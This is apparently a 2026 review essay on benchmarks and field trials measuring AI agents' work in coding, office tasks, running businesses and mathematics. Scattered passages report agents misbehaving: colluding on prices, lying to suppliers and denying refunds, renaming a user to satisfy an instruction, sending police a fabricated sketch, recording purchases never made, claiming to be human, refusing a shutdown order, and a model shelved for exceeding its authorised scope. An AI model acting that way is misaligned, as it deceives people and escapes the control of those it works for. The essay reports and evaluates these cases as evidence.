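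| Cost and time | Good figures for running the agents; little on the cost of reviewing their work |
| Authority | Very little, since most benchmarks confine agents to a closed-off test environment |
| Certifier | Mostly companies that sell agents, models or benchmarks |

The evidence on quality has improved most. Two years ago, claims about coding agents rested on whether their code passed tests, whereas FrontierCode now assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept it. The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is also fairly good. Agents that do well on DeepSWE can't simply be repeating published fixes, so the objection that agents rely on memorised patterns is weaker in coding than it was when SWE-bench was the usual benchmark.

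The missing share matters most to the investors' claim. No benchmark score can show whether an agent covers most of a programmer's hours or, as at the bus company, only most of her jobs. The lack of scores for typical professionals is almost as serious a gap. A score of 53% on FrontierCode's hardest tasks might be better or worse than theirs, because a competent programmer who is new to a project would also fail to meet some of its maintainers' preferences. Giving such programmers the same tasks, under the same time limit, would settle that question.

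## The evidence from analysis and office work

Office work also produces things people can inspect, but it rarely has pass-or-fail tests. For example, a letting agency that manages 300 flats sends every landlord a monthly report, keeps a spreadsheet of unpaid rent and updates several records whenever a tenant renews. If the report gives the wrong rent, nothing crashes to reveal the mistake, so someone, possibly the landlord, has to notice it.

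Researchers have graded agents' analysis and office work in several ways, and the results differ widely. In February 2026, the best agent matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in one test and 4% in another.

### Documents judged against a professional's

The 74% comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to America's GDP. Each occupation has high total earnings, and at least 60% of its tasks are done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished version and often some files to work from. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

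One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The request lists the five musicians and their equipment, puts the drummer's loudspeaker at "about the 10 o'clock position", and explains how to number the loudspeakers. On a real tour, a sound technician would have to learn most of this by asking the band.

Other experts in the same occupation then compare the agent's work with the professional's, without labels showing which is which. They could sometimes guess, as when xAI's Grok referred to itself by name in 2025. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the expert rates the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% when the test came out in 2025. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of three such tests for Epoch AI.

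GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and lost 26%, so its work on these tasks was clearly better than theirs. This is probably the best support that Sequoia Capital's investors could cite for premise 4, that what agents do in coding carries over to other work.

But someone can prefer one piece of work to another and still not accept it. A manager at the letting agency might choose a clear, attractive report that gets one landlord's rent wrong over a messy but correct one, and the landlord would still send it back. The score also counts all losses equally, however serious the fault. In 2025, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs had stray black squares until OpenAI added an instruction to check the layout. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, which is much more serious. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

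Nobody corrects the agent during the task, but most of the human help comes earlier, in the request. Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026). Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request left out some of the context. They also excluded work that involves talking to people, using a company's own software or relying heavily on unwritten know-how. The agency's monthly report might qualify, but deciding what to tell a landlord whose tenant has stopped paying would not.

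OpenAI reported a higher score, 83.0%, in its March launch post for GPT-5.4, but it gave no score for Astra in September. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models on GDPval's tasks by comparing their work with one another's. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo ratings with margins of error of about 25 points, so the three are effectively tied. By the usual formula, a nine-point lead means that a judge would prefer Opus's work 51% of the time. The ratings don't show how the leaders compare with professionals. They also can't show progress since the spring, because Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale in September.

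### Freelance projects

The 4% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, first author on the ten-ability definition of AGI, is also a senior author on the index's paper. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, for $41 each on average. The final set has 240 projects, including some from other sources. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

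In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and in photorealistic pictures. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to fit a recorded voiceover. The agent gets the brief and the client's files. It succeeds if a majority of three evaluators judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

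When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score appears to be the highest published, and there are no published scores yet for Astra or Opus 5.5.

Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from the harness. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project. Agents now get up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would. But Opus 4.8 had all this too, so Fable's lead over it must come from the model or from its larger budget, which was $150 per project instead of $50. If Fable spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950,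 well above the average price of the human work. The real cost is lower, because the centre set the budget so that few runs would reach it. However, the client would also have to check the projects to find the one in six that is acceptable.

That can be difficult. One project required an architectural model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. Anyone who checked only the picture would have missed the problem with the model. An AI judge that the centre tried accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, which gives some support to rankings that rely on AI judges, but not to their absolute scores.

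### Why the two tests disagree

Differences in grading standards explain less of the gap than one might expect. Both tests compare the agent's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a reasonable client would accept the work. Such a client could reject some work that an expert would prefer to the professional's, but probably not 70% of it.

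The index's graders aren't obviously better either, even though Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they agree 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts. Evaluators who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on 94% of them.

The work differs much more. GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the index leans towards design, animation, architecture and audio, partly because its organisers wanted results that evaluators could view or hear in a web browser. Models are much weaker at design tasks, such as making a convincing ring, than at writing.

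The projects are also longer, but length doesn't seem to be what makes them hard. The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken people and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The letting agency therefore can't use METR's time horizons to decide, even roughly, which jobs to hand over. It can't use the 15.8% for this either. That figure is good evidence about freelance design, but the agency's work is much closer to report writing and data retrieval, which were among the few early successes on the index.

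### Records and programs

Other tests check the state of a computer system after an agent has worked in it. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) draws on workflows that businesses run through Zapier, which connects programs such as inboxes, calendars and customer databases. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent works in simulated versions of the programs, where it has to find out which commands each one accepts, follow company policies and avoid being misled by irrelevant records.

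Software then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a later version that has 600 public tasks and gives no credit for checks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. At the letting agency, for example, an agent that sent no contracts would pass a check that no tenant received two copies.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers more kinds of work, with over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields that more than 250 professionals helped produce. The agent uses real programs through a graphical interface or the command line, and the grader compares its output with a hidden reference (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026).

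*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on operating a computer through its windows and menus. Its 108 tasks require an agent to carry information between programs to complete a piece of work, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the agent can ask a simulated user for information or permission. This is closer to office work than GDPval, where the request has to contain everything the agent needs.

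OpenAI published these scores at Astra's launch:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% | 65.7% | | 70.2% |

Models have improved a lot on AutomationBench. In April, the best models scored below 10%, and Astra more than doubled Sol's score. Astra's lead is smaller on OSWorld 2.0, but in OpenAI's simulations it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

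Agents score about three quarters on the table's measure of computer work, over half on professional work and two fifths on business administration, but these scores can't be read as the share of each kind of work that agents can do. The OSWorld figure gives partial credit for unfinished tasks and leaves out tasks that need the internet. In June, under a rule that counted only tasks completed in full, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6%. The rise to 72.6% three months later reflects changes in the model, task set and scoring rule, and the scoring rule may matter most.

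### Nine steps out of ten

When a tenant renews, a letting agency might have ten steps to complete, such as changing the rent in the accounts, recording the new end date, sending the contract and updating the deposit's registration. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps in every renewal scores 90% if each step earns a tenth of the credit, but 0% if only finished renewals count.

Two other agents could earn the same 90% with partial credit and do very differently under the stricter rule:

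| What the agent does | Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Misses one step in every renewal | 90% | 0% |
| Has a separate 90% chance of completing each step | 90% on average | 35% on average |
| Completes nine renewals in ten and never starts the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The agency would probably prefer the third agent, because a clerk can easily see which renewals are still to do. The first agent could be nearly as good if it always missed the same step, such as registering the deposit. The clerk could do that step herself and leave the rest to the agent, so the 0% score would greatly understate its usefulness. If it missed a different step each time, she would have to check all 1,000 entries to find the 100 gaps, and the 90% score would overstate how much work the agent saved her.

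Partial credit also depends on how the test's designers divide up the work. Putting a contract on the agency's letterhead may earn as much credit as charging the right rent. Counting only fully completed tasks avoids this problem but can fail an agent for a trivial fault. It is usually the better measure for unsupervised work, since nobody is there to do a missing step.

The full-completion rate is hard to infer from an average partial score. If Astra averages 72.6%, it might complete 72.6% of the tasks and make no progress on the others, or complete none but get most of the way through all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the average alone doesn't rule them out.

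Agents' Last Exam also allows partial credit, and only a perfect score counts as a full pass, according to *AgentTime* (2026). OpenAI's table doesn't specify whether Astra's 59.3% is an average score or a full-pass rate. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* lists Claude Fable 5's June results as an average score of 40.5% and a full-pass rate of 22.0%. OpenAI reports 48.7% for Fable 5, which is much closer to the average score, so Astra's 59.3% probably includes partial credit too. If Astra's ratio of full passes to average score matched Fable 5's, it would fully pass about a third of the tasks. This is a rough guess, because it relies on a minor news site's figures and the two sets of runs may have used different settings. On the hardest tier of tasks, the June paper reported an average full-pass rate below 1%.

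AutomationBench can also produce both a full-completion rate and a partial score, according to *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026), and OpenAI again doesn't specify which it used. Either way, Astra finishes at most 41.4% of the tasks, because an agent's full-completion rate can't exceed its partial score.

### Banking, consulting and law

The third test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, APEX-Agents, covers the highly paid work that people often mean by "analysis". Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI. In February, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 30% of the tasks.

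One task is to decide whether data leaked from a company counts as personal data under European law. The folder contains details of the leak and articles about the law, along with files about another client and privacy laws from outside Europe. A junior lawyer would have to sort through similar clutter, whereas GDPval's tasks include only what the agent needs. The leak task and others in its benchmark take a professional about two hours on average, so their length can't explain the low score.

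The review covers Opus 4.6's work on all three tests. The model scored 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, and Brand and Burnham thought it might beat 74% on GDPval, so how competent it looks depends heavily on the test. Clutter may explain much of the gap between GDPval and APEX-Agents, but APEX-Agents also gives the model no web access and uses an AI judge to check its answer against a list of required facts. An expert comparing two memos may prefer one with a missing fact if the other is worse, but on APEX-Agents the missing fact still counts against the answer.

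The 70% failure rate may overstate how often agents fail at ordinary work. Mercor's reviewers used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham suspected that a clumsy harness with 79 tools held the agents back. They also couldn't tell whether the tasks represented the three professions well. The result is ten months old, and newer models would probably do better. But it is independent of the companies that sell the agents, and it is a reason not to assume that GDPval's 74% applies to work at a bank.

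In legal work, one invented court case can ruin an otherwise excellent memo. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 private legal tasks, built with the legal AI company Harvey. Work that contains a material falsehood gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This seems the right rule for a document that a client will rely on. Under GDPval's rule, the same memo could win its comparison if the expert didn't notice the invention.

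Agents do no better at data analysis. *DSAgentBench* (2026) tests them on whole data-science projects on a real computer, from obtaining the data to building a model, and reports low success rates even for the strongest agents. On OpenAI's internal data-science tasks, Astra scored 40.9% and Fable 5 scored 34.7%. OpenAI has an incentive to choose tests on which Astra does well, so the low score is more credible than a high one would have been.

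In the most realistic study, Epoch AI tested agents on tasks that its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it sets for employees. The agents had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead in October, earning 65% of the available credit on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard for an employee.

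Epoch is one small organisation, and people who assess whether AI can do their own jobs may judge it strictly. Still, the study provides a real example of the difference between partial and full credit. An agent that does two thirds of what a good employee would do may be very useful to that employee without being able to replace her.

### Which office work meets the definition

No result here covers the whole of office work, but some kinds come much closer than others to meeting the narrow functional definition.

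Agents come closest to meeting the definition when they write self-contained documents. If the letting agency puts the month's figures in a folder and explains what the landlord should receive, an agent can probably write the report as well as an experienced person. On GDPval, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons without anyone correcting it during the task, and the leading models have improved since. The comparison class is demanding, because these professionals had far more than the two years' experience in the bus company example. Agents therefore meet the definition on quality and comparison class for this kind of work. But a person still has to gather the material, state the job precisely and read the result, which adds to the cost. GDPval also doesn't test whether agents stay within their authority, and nobody knows how many of the losing documents contained mistakes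 that would have done real damage.

The claim may hold for a wide range of such documents. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI had improved gradually across many tasks at once rather than suddenly mastering a few. But they included only tasks they considered suitable for language models, so the study can't show how much office work is unsuitable.

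The evidence no longer supports the claim when the agent has to find the relevant material itself. A 30% success rate in banking, consulting and law is too low for an employer to rely on, even if the tasks were unusually hard. Someone would have to supervise the agent closely enough to catch the 70% of tasks it fails. A newer model might meet the definition for some of this work, but confirming that would require testing it on cluttered files and giving professionals the same tasks.

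Agents don't meet the definition for updating records without supervision either. Astra leaves at least 58% of AutomationBench's tasks unfinished, and a wrong entry can cause trouble long after the agent finishes. At the letting agency, an agent could prepare the changes for each renewal and a clerk could approve them. This would save some typing, but the clerk would still be responsible for getting all ten steps right.

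Agents clearly do not meet the definition in freelance design and multimedia. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with professionals on real jobs. It gives the agents generous time, tools and budgets, but the best published result is success on about one job in six.

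## The evidence from planning and running organisations

Suppose a campsite owner asks an agent to plan the coming season. Within minutes it gives her a sensible plan with monthly prices, a rota for four wardens, a budget and a date for repainting the showers. If experts compared this plan with an experienced manager's, as GDPval's graders compare documents, they might well prefer the agent's.

Then in July the drains block, the best warden resigns and a nearby rival site cuts its prices. The manager has to notice that bookings are falling and work out whether the cause is the rival's prices or the smell from the drains. She uses money meant for the playground to pay a plumber, who would rather finish a bigger job first, and she persuades an angry family to stay. Nobody has written her a request for any of this. The claim that agents can do an organisation's planning is much stronger if it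 includes handling unexpected problems like these.

Experts need only an afternoon to mark an AI agent's plan for running a campsite, but testing how well the agent runs one takes a whole season. That test gives one result, which may owe more to the weather than to the agent's management, and there is no identical campsite for a person to run at the same time. Newer models will be available by autumn, and if the owner switches to one halfway through, the season won't be a clean test of either. Researchers can simulate the same year as often as they like, but they have to make up how the guests and tradespeople behave.

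### A simulated vending machine

The best-known simulation comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent emails suppliers, searches for products and checks its stock and cash. A sub-agent stands in for the person who fills the vending machine, collects the money and sets the prices. Every action advances the simulated clock.

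The current version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Some suppliers overcharge, some deliveries never arrive and some customers want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the score as the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Few of the decisions are difficult on their own, but the agent has to keep thousands of them consistent.

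In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year in the standard version of the simulation. Opus 5 made 18% of that, but the comparison is unfair because the standard version has no rival agents and Opus 5 faced two. People who actually played through the simulated year might also earn much less than the estimate.

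A fixed rule is a firmer standard. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, an agent runs a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, and it pays for every visit to restock one. Cans earn nothing while they sit in the warehouse, but a van that delivers only six of them loses money. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based method of controlling stock. A very simple rule of this kind would send a van whenever a machine is down to ten cans. The result counts against the four agents because a manager could do as well as the rule just by following it. The fifth agent did at least as well as the rule, so at least one current agent can handle the task.

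### Real shops and a real café

Real customers try tricks that a simulation's programmers didn't think of. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, which they named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In its first review, Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

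A second phase used newer models, gave the agent customer-tracking software, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reported that December that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, but legal trouble and manipulation continued, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. At *The Wall Street Journal*, a second agent acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the shopkeeper agent there started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had also persuaded it to give away its stock.

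By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He gave no figures, and his company sets agents up in business, but the improvement since the tungsten cubes seems real. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a harder trial, in which about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* asked an Andon agent to buy supplies for a conference. Dozens of requests arrived at once, and the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived barely in time. The false records are more worrying than the lost orders because the agent relied on them for every later decision.

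In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses, which have staff, landlords and inspectors:

| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | Luna | Mona |
| Model at opening | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Google's Gemini |
| Starting money | $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| People do | Greeting, shelving, cleaning up | Making and serving coffee |
| Latest reported result | $60,000 left in September | No profit yet in November |

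Opening the café went well. The agent analysed the lease and drew up a plan as soon as it received the document, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). Like the campsite owner's February plan, each of these tasks has a clear end.

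The agent did badly at the ongoing task of keeping the café stocked. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff warned that they would probably explode (Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon's account). On some days there was too much bread and on others none. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes an Andon employee who blamed the model's limited memory. Once an old order dropped out of the text the model could process, the agent could no longer take it into account. This explains the excess gloves but hardly explains why the agent bought eggs that the kitchen had no stove to cook.

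The agent later made a mistake unrelated to memory. Over the summer it noticed that the café was throwing pastries away, and it stopped ordering any fresh food. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that in November the only thing to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball, and lunchtime customers were walking out. The Vietnamese site gives the wrong month for the café's opening, so its details need some caution, but it names the barista who described this.

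Eliminating waste can reduce the café's profit. Suppose a bun costs the café 10 kronor and sells for 40. Each unsold bun loses 10 kronor, while each sale missed because the buns have run out loses 30 in profit. The café should therefore order another bun whenever the chance of selling it is above 10/40, or 25%. The most profitable order meets demand on about three days in four, and on most of those days some buns will be thrown away. If people who come for a bun also buy coffee, the café should order even more. By trying to eliminate waste, the agent gave up sales that would have earned more than the extra waste cost.

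The agent running the San Francisco shop had trouble managing staff as well as stock. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day (SFist, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop shut for hours. The agent took months to act. It had written a staff handbook with a lateness policy, but did not remember the handbook until people at Andon Labs brought it up. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the agent followed the proper procedure when it dismissed the employee, but then recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview.

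The mistakes at these businesses are more informative than the losses, because plenty of people with good judgement have lost money on cafés and gift shops, but very few of them have bought eggs with no way to cook them. Much of the café's early spending went on one-off set-up costs, and the shop's balance probably leaves out the rent or the wages. The shop's lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or $37,500 over five months. Two full-time workers at, say, $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 more, yet the balance fell by only $40,000 in a shop that visitors found nearly empty. The staff also weren't trying very hard to sell. "We're just kind of seeing what goes right, what goes wrong," one of them says in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

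It isn't clear how much of the shop the agent runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input, and a "Board" of people who help when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. But one of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI keeps a checklist, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because it would leave the shop floor empty. He also calls the agent a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

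Two older experiments had agents work with colleagues rather than customers. The AI Village, which began in 2025, gave several agents their own computers, a shared public chat, and goals such as raising money for charity. They raised about $2,000 in their first month, though spectators could advise them. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from late 2024, placed agents in a simulated software company where language models played the staff. The best agent at first completed 24% of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but one incident is still instructive. An agent couldn't find the person it needed on the company's chat program, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

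### Staying within one's authority

The renaming satisfied the instruction on paper, but an employer would still object on practical grounds. Suppose the campsite owner lets her manager spend up to £500 without asking. That limit allows her to go on holiday. If the manager will spend £5,000 whenever it seems wise, then even if he usually spends it well, she has to keep watching the account, which is work she was paying him to take off her hands.

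Scores that count only money can reward a bad manager. In the summer vending runs, the agents emailed one another about prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Real shops could be taken to court for fixing prices this way, but any extra profit would raise an agent's score. Breaking rules doesn't always win, though. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article relies on a post citing Andon's results by Altman, whose company sells GPT-5.5.

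Some of the burden falls on people who never agreed to take part. The café's agent often messaged baristas outside working hours, which Swedish employers are not supposed to do. According to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, the agent also sent the police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, to support an application for outdoor seating. An officer had to deal with that, and the café's accounts don't include the officer's time.

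The agent did better in the *Fortune* trial. When one editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff and presented a request as officially approved, the agent turned the request down. It also refused when a staff member told it to shut down and hand control to a human. Whether that second refusal was good depends on whether the staff member had the authority to give the order. An agent has to know who may give which orders, and people rarely write that down.

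In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of its leading model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to work in, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. A functionalist could fairly say that this has no bearing on ability if the claim is only that the model can produce certain results. But the investors talk about agents one can "hire", and anyone hiring an agent also needs it to stay within its authority. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model, despite commercial reasons to sell it, suggests that the company took a similar view.

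### The billion-dollar company

Lex Fridman's criterion, which Huang accepted in March, is a much more ambitious test of management. It requires an AI to build a technology company worth $1 billion, though Huang interprets it to mean that the value doesn't have to last.

No result in these experiments comes close to meeting the criterion. By August 2025, seven vending machines had brought in just over $14,000 in total sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The criterion would be a poor one even if an agent met it, because one success is weaker evidence the more agents have tried.

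If each attempt has a small chance *p* of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a mediocre agent has a 1 in 25,000 chance of producing a billion-dollar product by luck. If ten such agents try, the chance that any succeeds is 0.04%, so a success would be strong evidence that the agents were better than mediocre. The chance rises to 98% if 100,000 try, and a success is then almost no evidence of skill. At $100,000 each, the amount Luna received, those 100,000 attempts would cost $10 billion and produce about four billion-dollar companies. The investors would lose most of their money, but news coverage would focus on the four successes.

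This is plausible because agents are easy to copy. The same reasoning applies to people, which is why investors are more impressed by a founder's third success than by her first. Huang's proviso makes luck more important, since investors' excitement can make a company worth a billion dollars for a month. A company might attract money because an AI runs it, just as some customers visit the shop in San Francisco because they have heard about the experiment.

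The criterion is also far too hard as a test of ordinary competence, because an agent could run most of the world's small businesses perfectly and still fail it. The campsite owner has kept her business going for twenty years, but she will never be worth a billion dollars, and the same is true of nearly everyone else who manages things well.

A better test would give 50 agents and 50 people with some management experience the same kind of kiosk and the same money for a year. The organisers would list all 100 participants in advance and publish every result, including the bankruptcies. Petersson suggests a cheaper test in which companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. This would reveal foolish decisions such as the one about the eggs. But the real company wouldn't carry out the agent's decisions, so the agent would never have to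 deal with their effects. If it cut the campsite's prices in May, for example, nobody would find out whether more people came in July.

### What large companies report

Most companies use agents for narrower work than running a shop. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The two percentages describe different groups, so they don't show how many of the firms scaling agents make money from them. The earnings figure also counts even small effects and relies on what respondents believe about their own company.

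One explanation is that agents can't yet do the work. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company dropped an AI system for managing stock after nine months because it miscounted what was in the shops and slowed the baristas down. An organisation's willingness to use a tool won't make it useful if it can't count reliably. But this is one failed product, and if most agents were this bad, the share of large firms scaling them probably wouldn't have risen by 13 percentage points in a year.

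The other explanation is that organisations are slow to change. A company that gives its clerks agents but keeps the same approvals, meetings and number of clerks will pay for the agents and save little. Earnings can also stay flat when agents work well, if competitors have them too and customers get the savings as lower prices. If slow change is the cause, the 37% should start to rise once the newer adopters have had time to reorganise. McKinsey could check this by comparing firms that have used agents for three years with those that began last spring. If the longer-term users do no better, slow reorganisation is an unlikely explanation.

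Petersson expects the real threat to established companies to come from new ones with no human staff, which have nothing to reorganise. His shop and café come closest to testing this idea. They began in April with no old habits or middle managers, and their founders wanted the agents to take charge, so slow change can't explain the gloves or the missing handbook. The first explanation therefore fits better for running a small business. For the narrower jobs that most large firms give to agents, the survey doesn't show which explanation fits better, and both are probably true of some companies.

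## The evidence from research

Suppose a plant scientist hears that some farms lose a third of their stored potatoes to rot. First she chooses a question, such as whether the rot starts in wet soil or in skins bruised by the harvesting machine. Then she designs a study in which she will take potatoes from 20 farms, have half of them dug up by hand and store them all in one shed. To carry it out, she weighs the rotten ones every week until March. When she judges the result, she sees that the hand-dug potatoes lasted longer, but they also lay nearer the door, where it was cooler, so she can't be sure why. Finally, she writes up the study so that others can check her reasoning and repeat the work.

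An agent could be excellent at one of these stages and useless at another. Most of the evidence from 2026 covers carrying out the work, usually on a question that a person chose. The most striking results come from mathematics, where carrying out the work means finding a proof.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI companies' claims in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also often didn't disclose how much they had spent or how much mathematicians had helped.

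Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance. Bloom runs a website of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom picked those he considered most difficult and interesting, provided that a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark states them as 68 conjectures. An agent gets one attempt to prove or disprove each, with no human help or internet access, and with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

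GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the result didn't count because the attempt cost $405.

Erdős posed that third problem in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, with enough numbers, the largest can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

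Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with bigger budgets, which brought the total to five problems solved at a cost of over $220,000. They made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and none succeeded. Yet Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts at it, so its successes are as uneven as GPT-5's were on METR's software tasks.

Astra's score of 3% is strong for these problems, most of which specialists have worked on for decades. No mathematician would expect to solve two of them in 68 attempts of three days each. At this stage of research, Astra is ahead of nearly all the professionals it could be compared with on this kind of problem.

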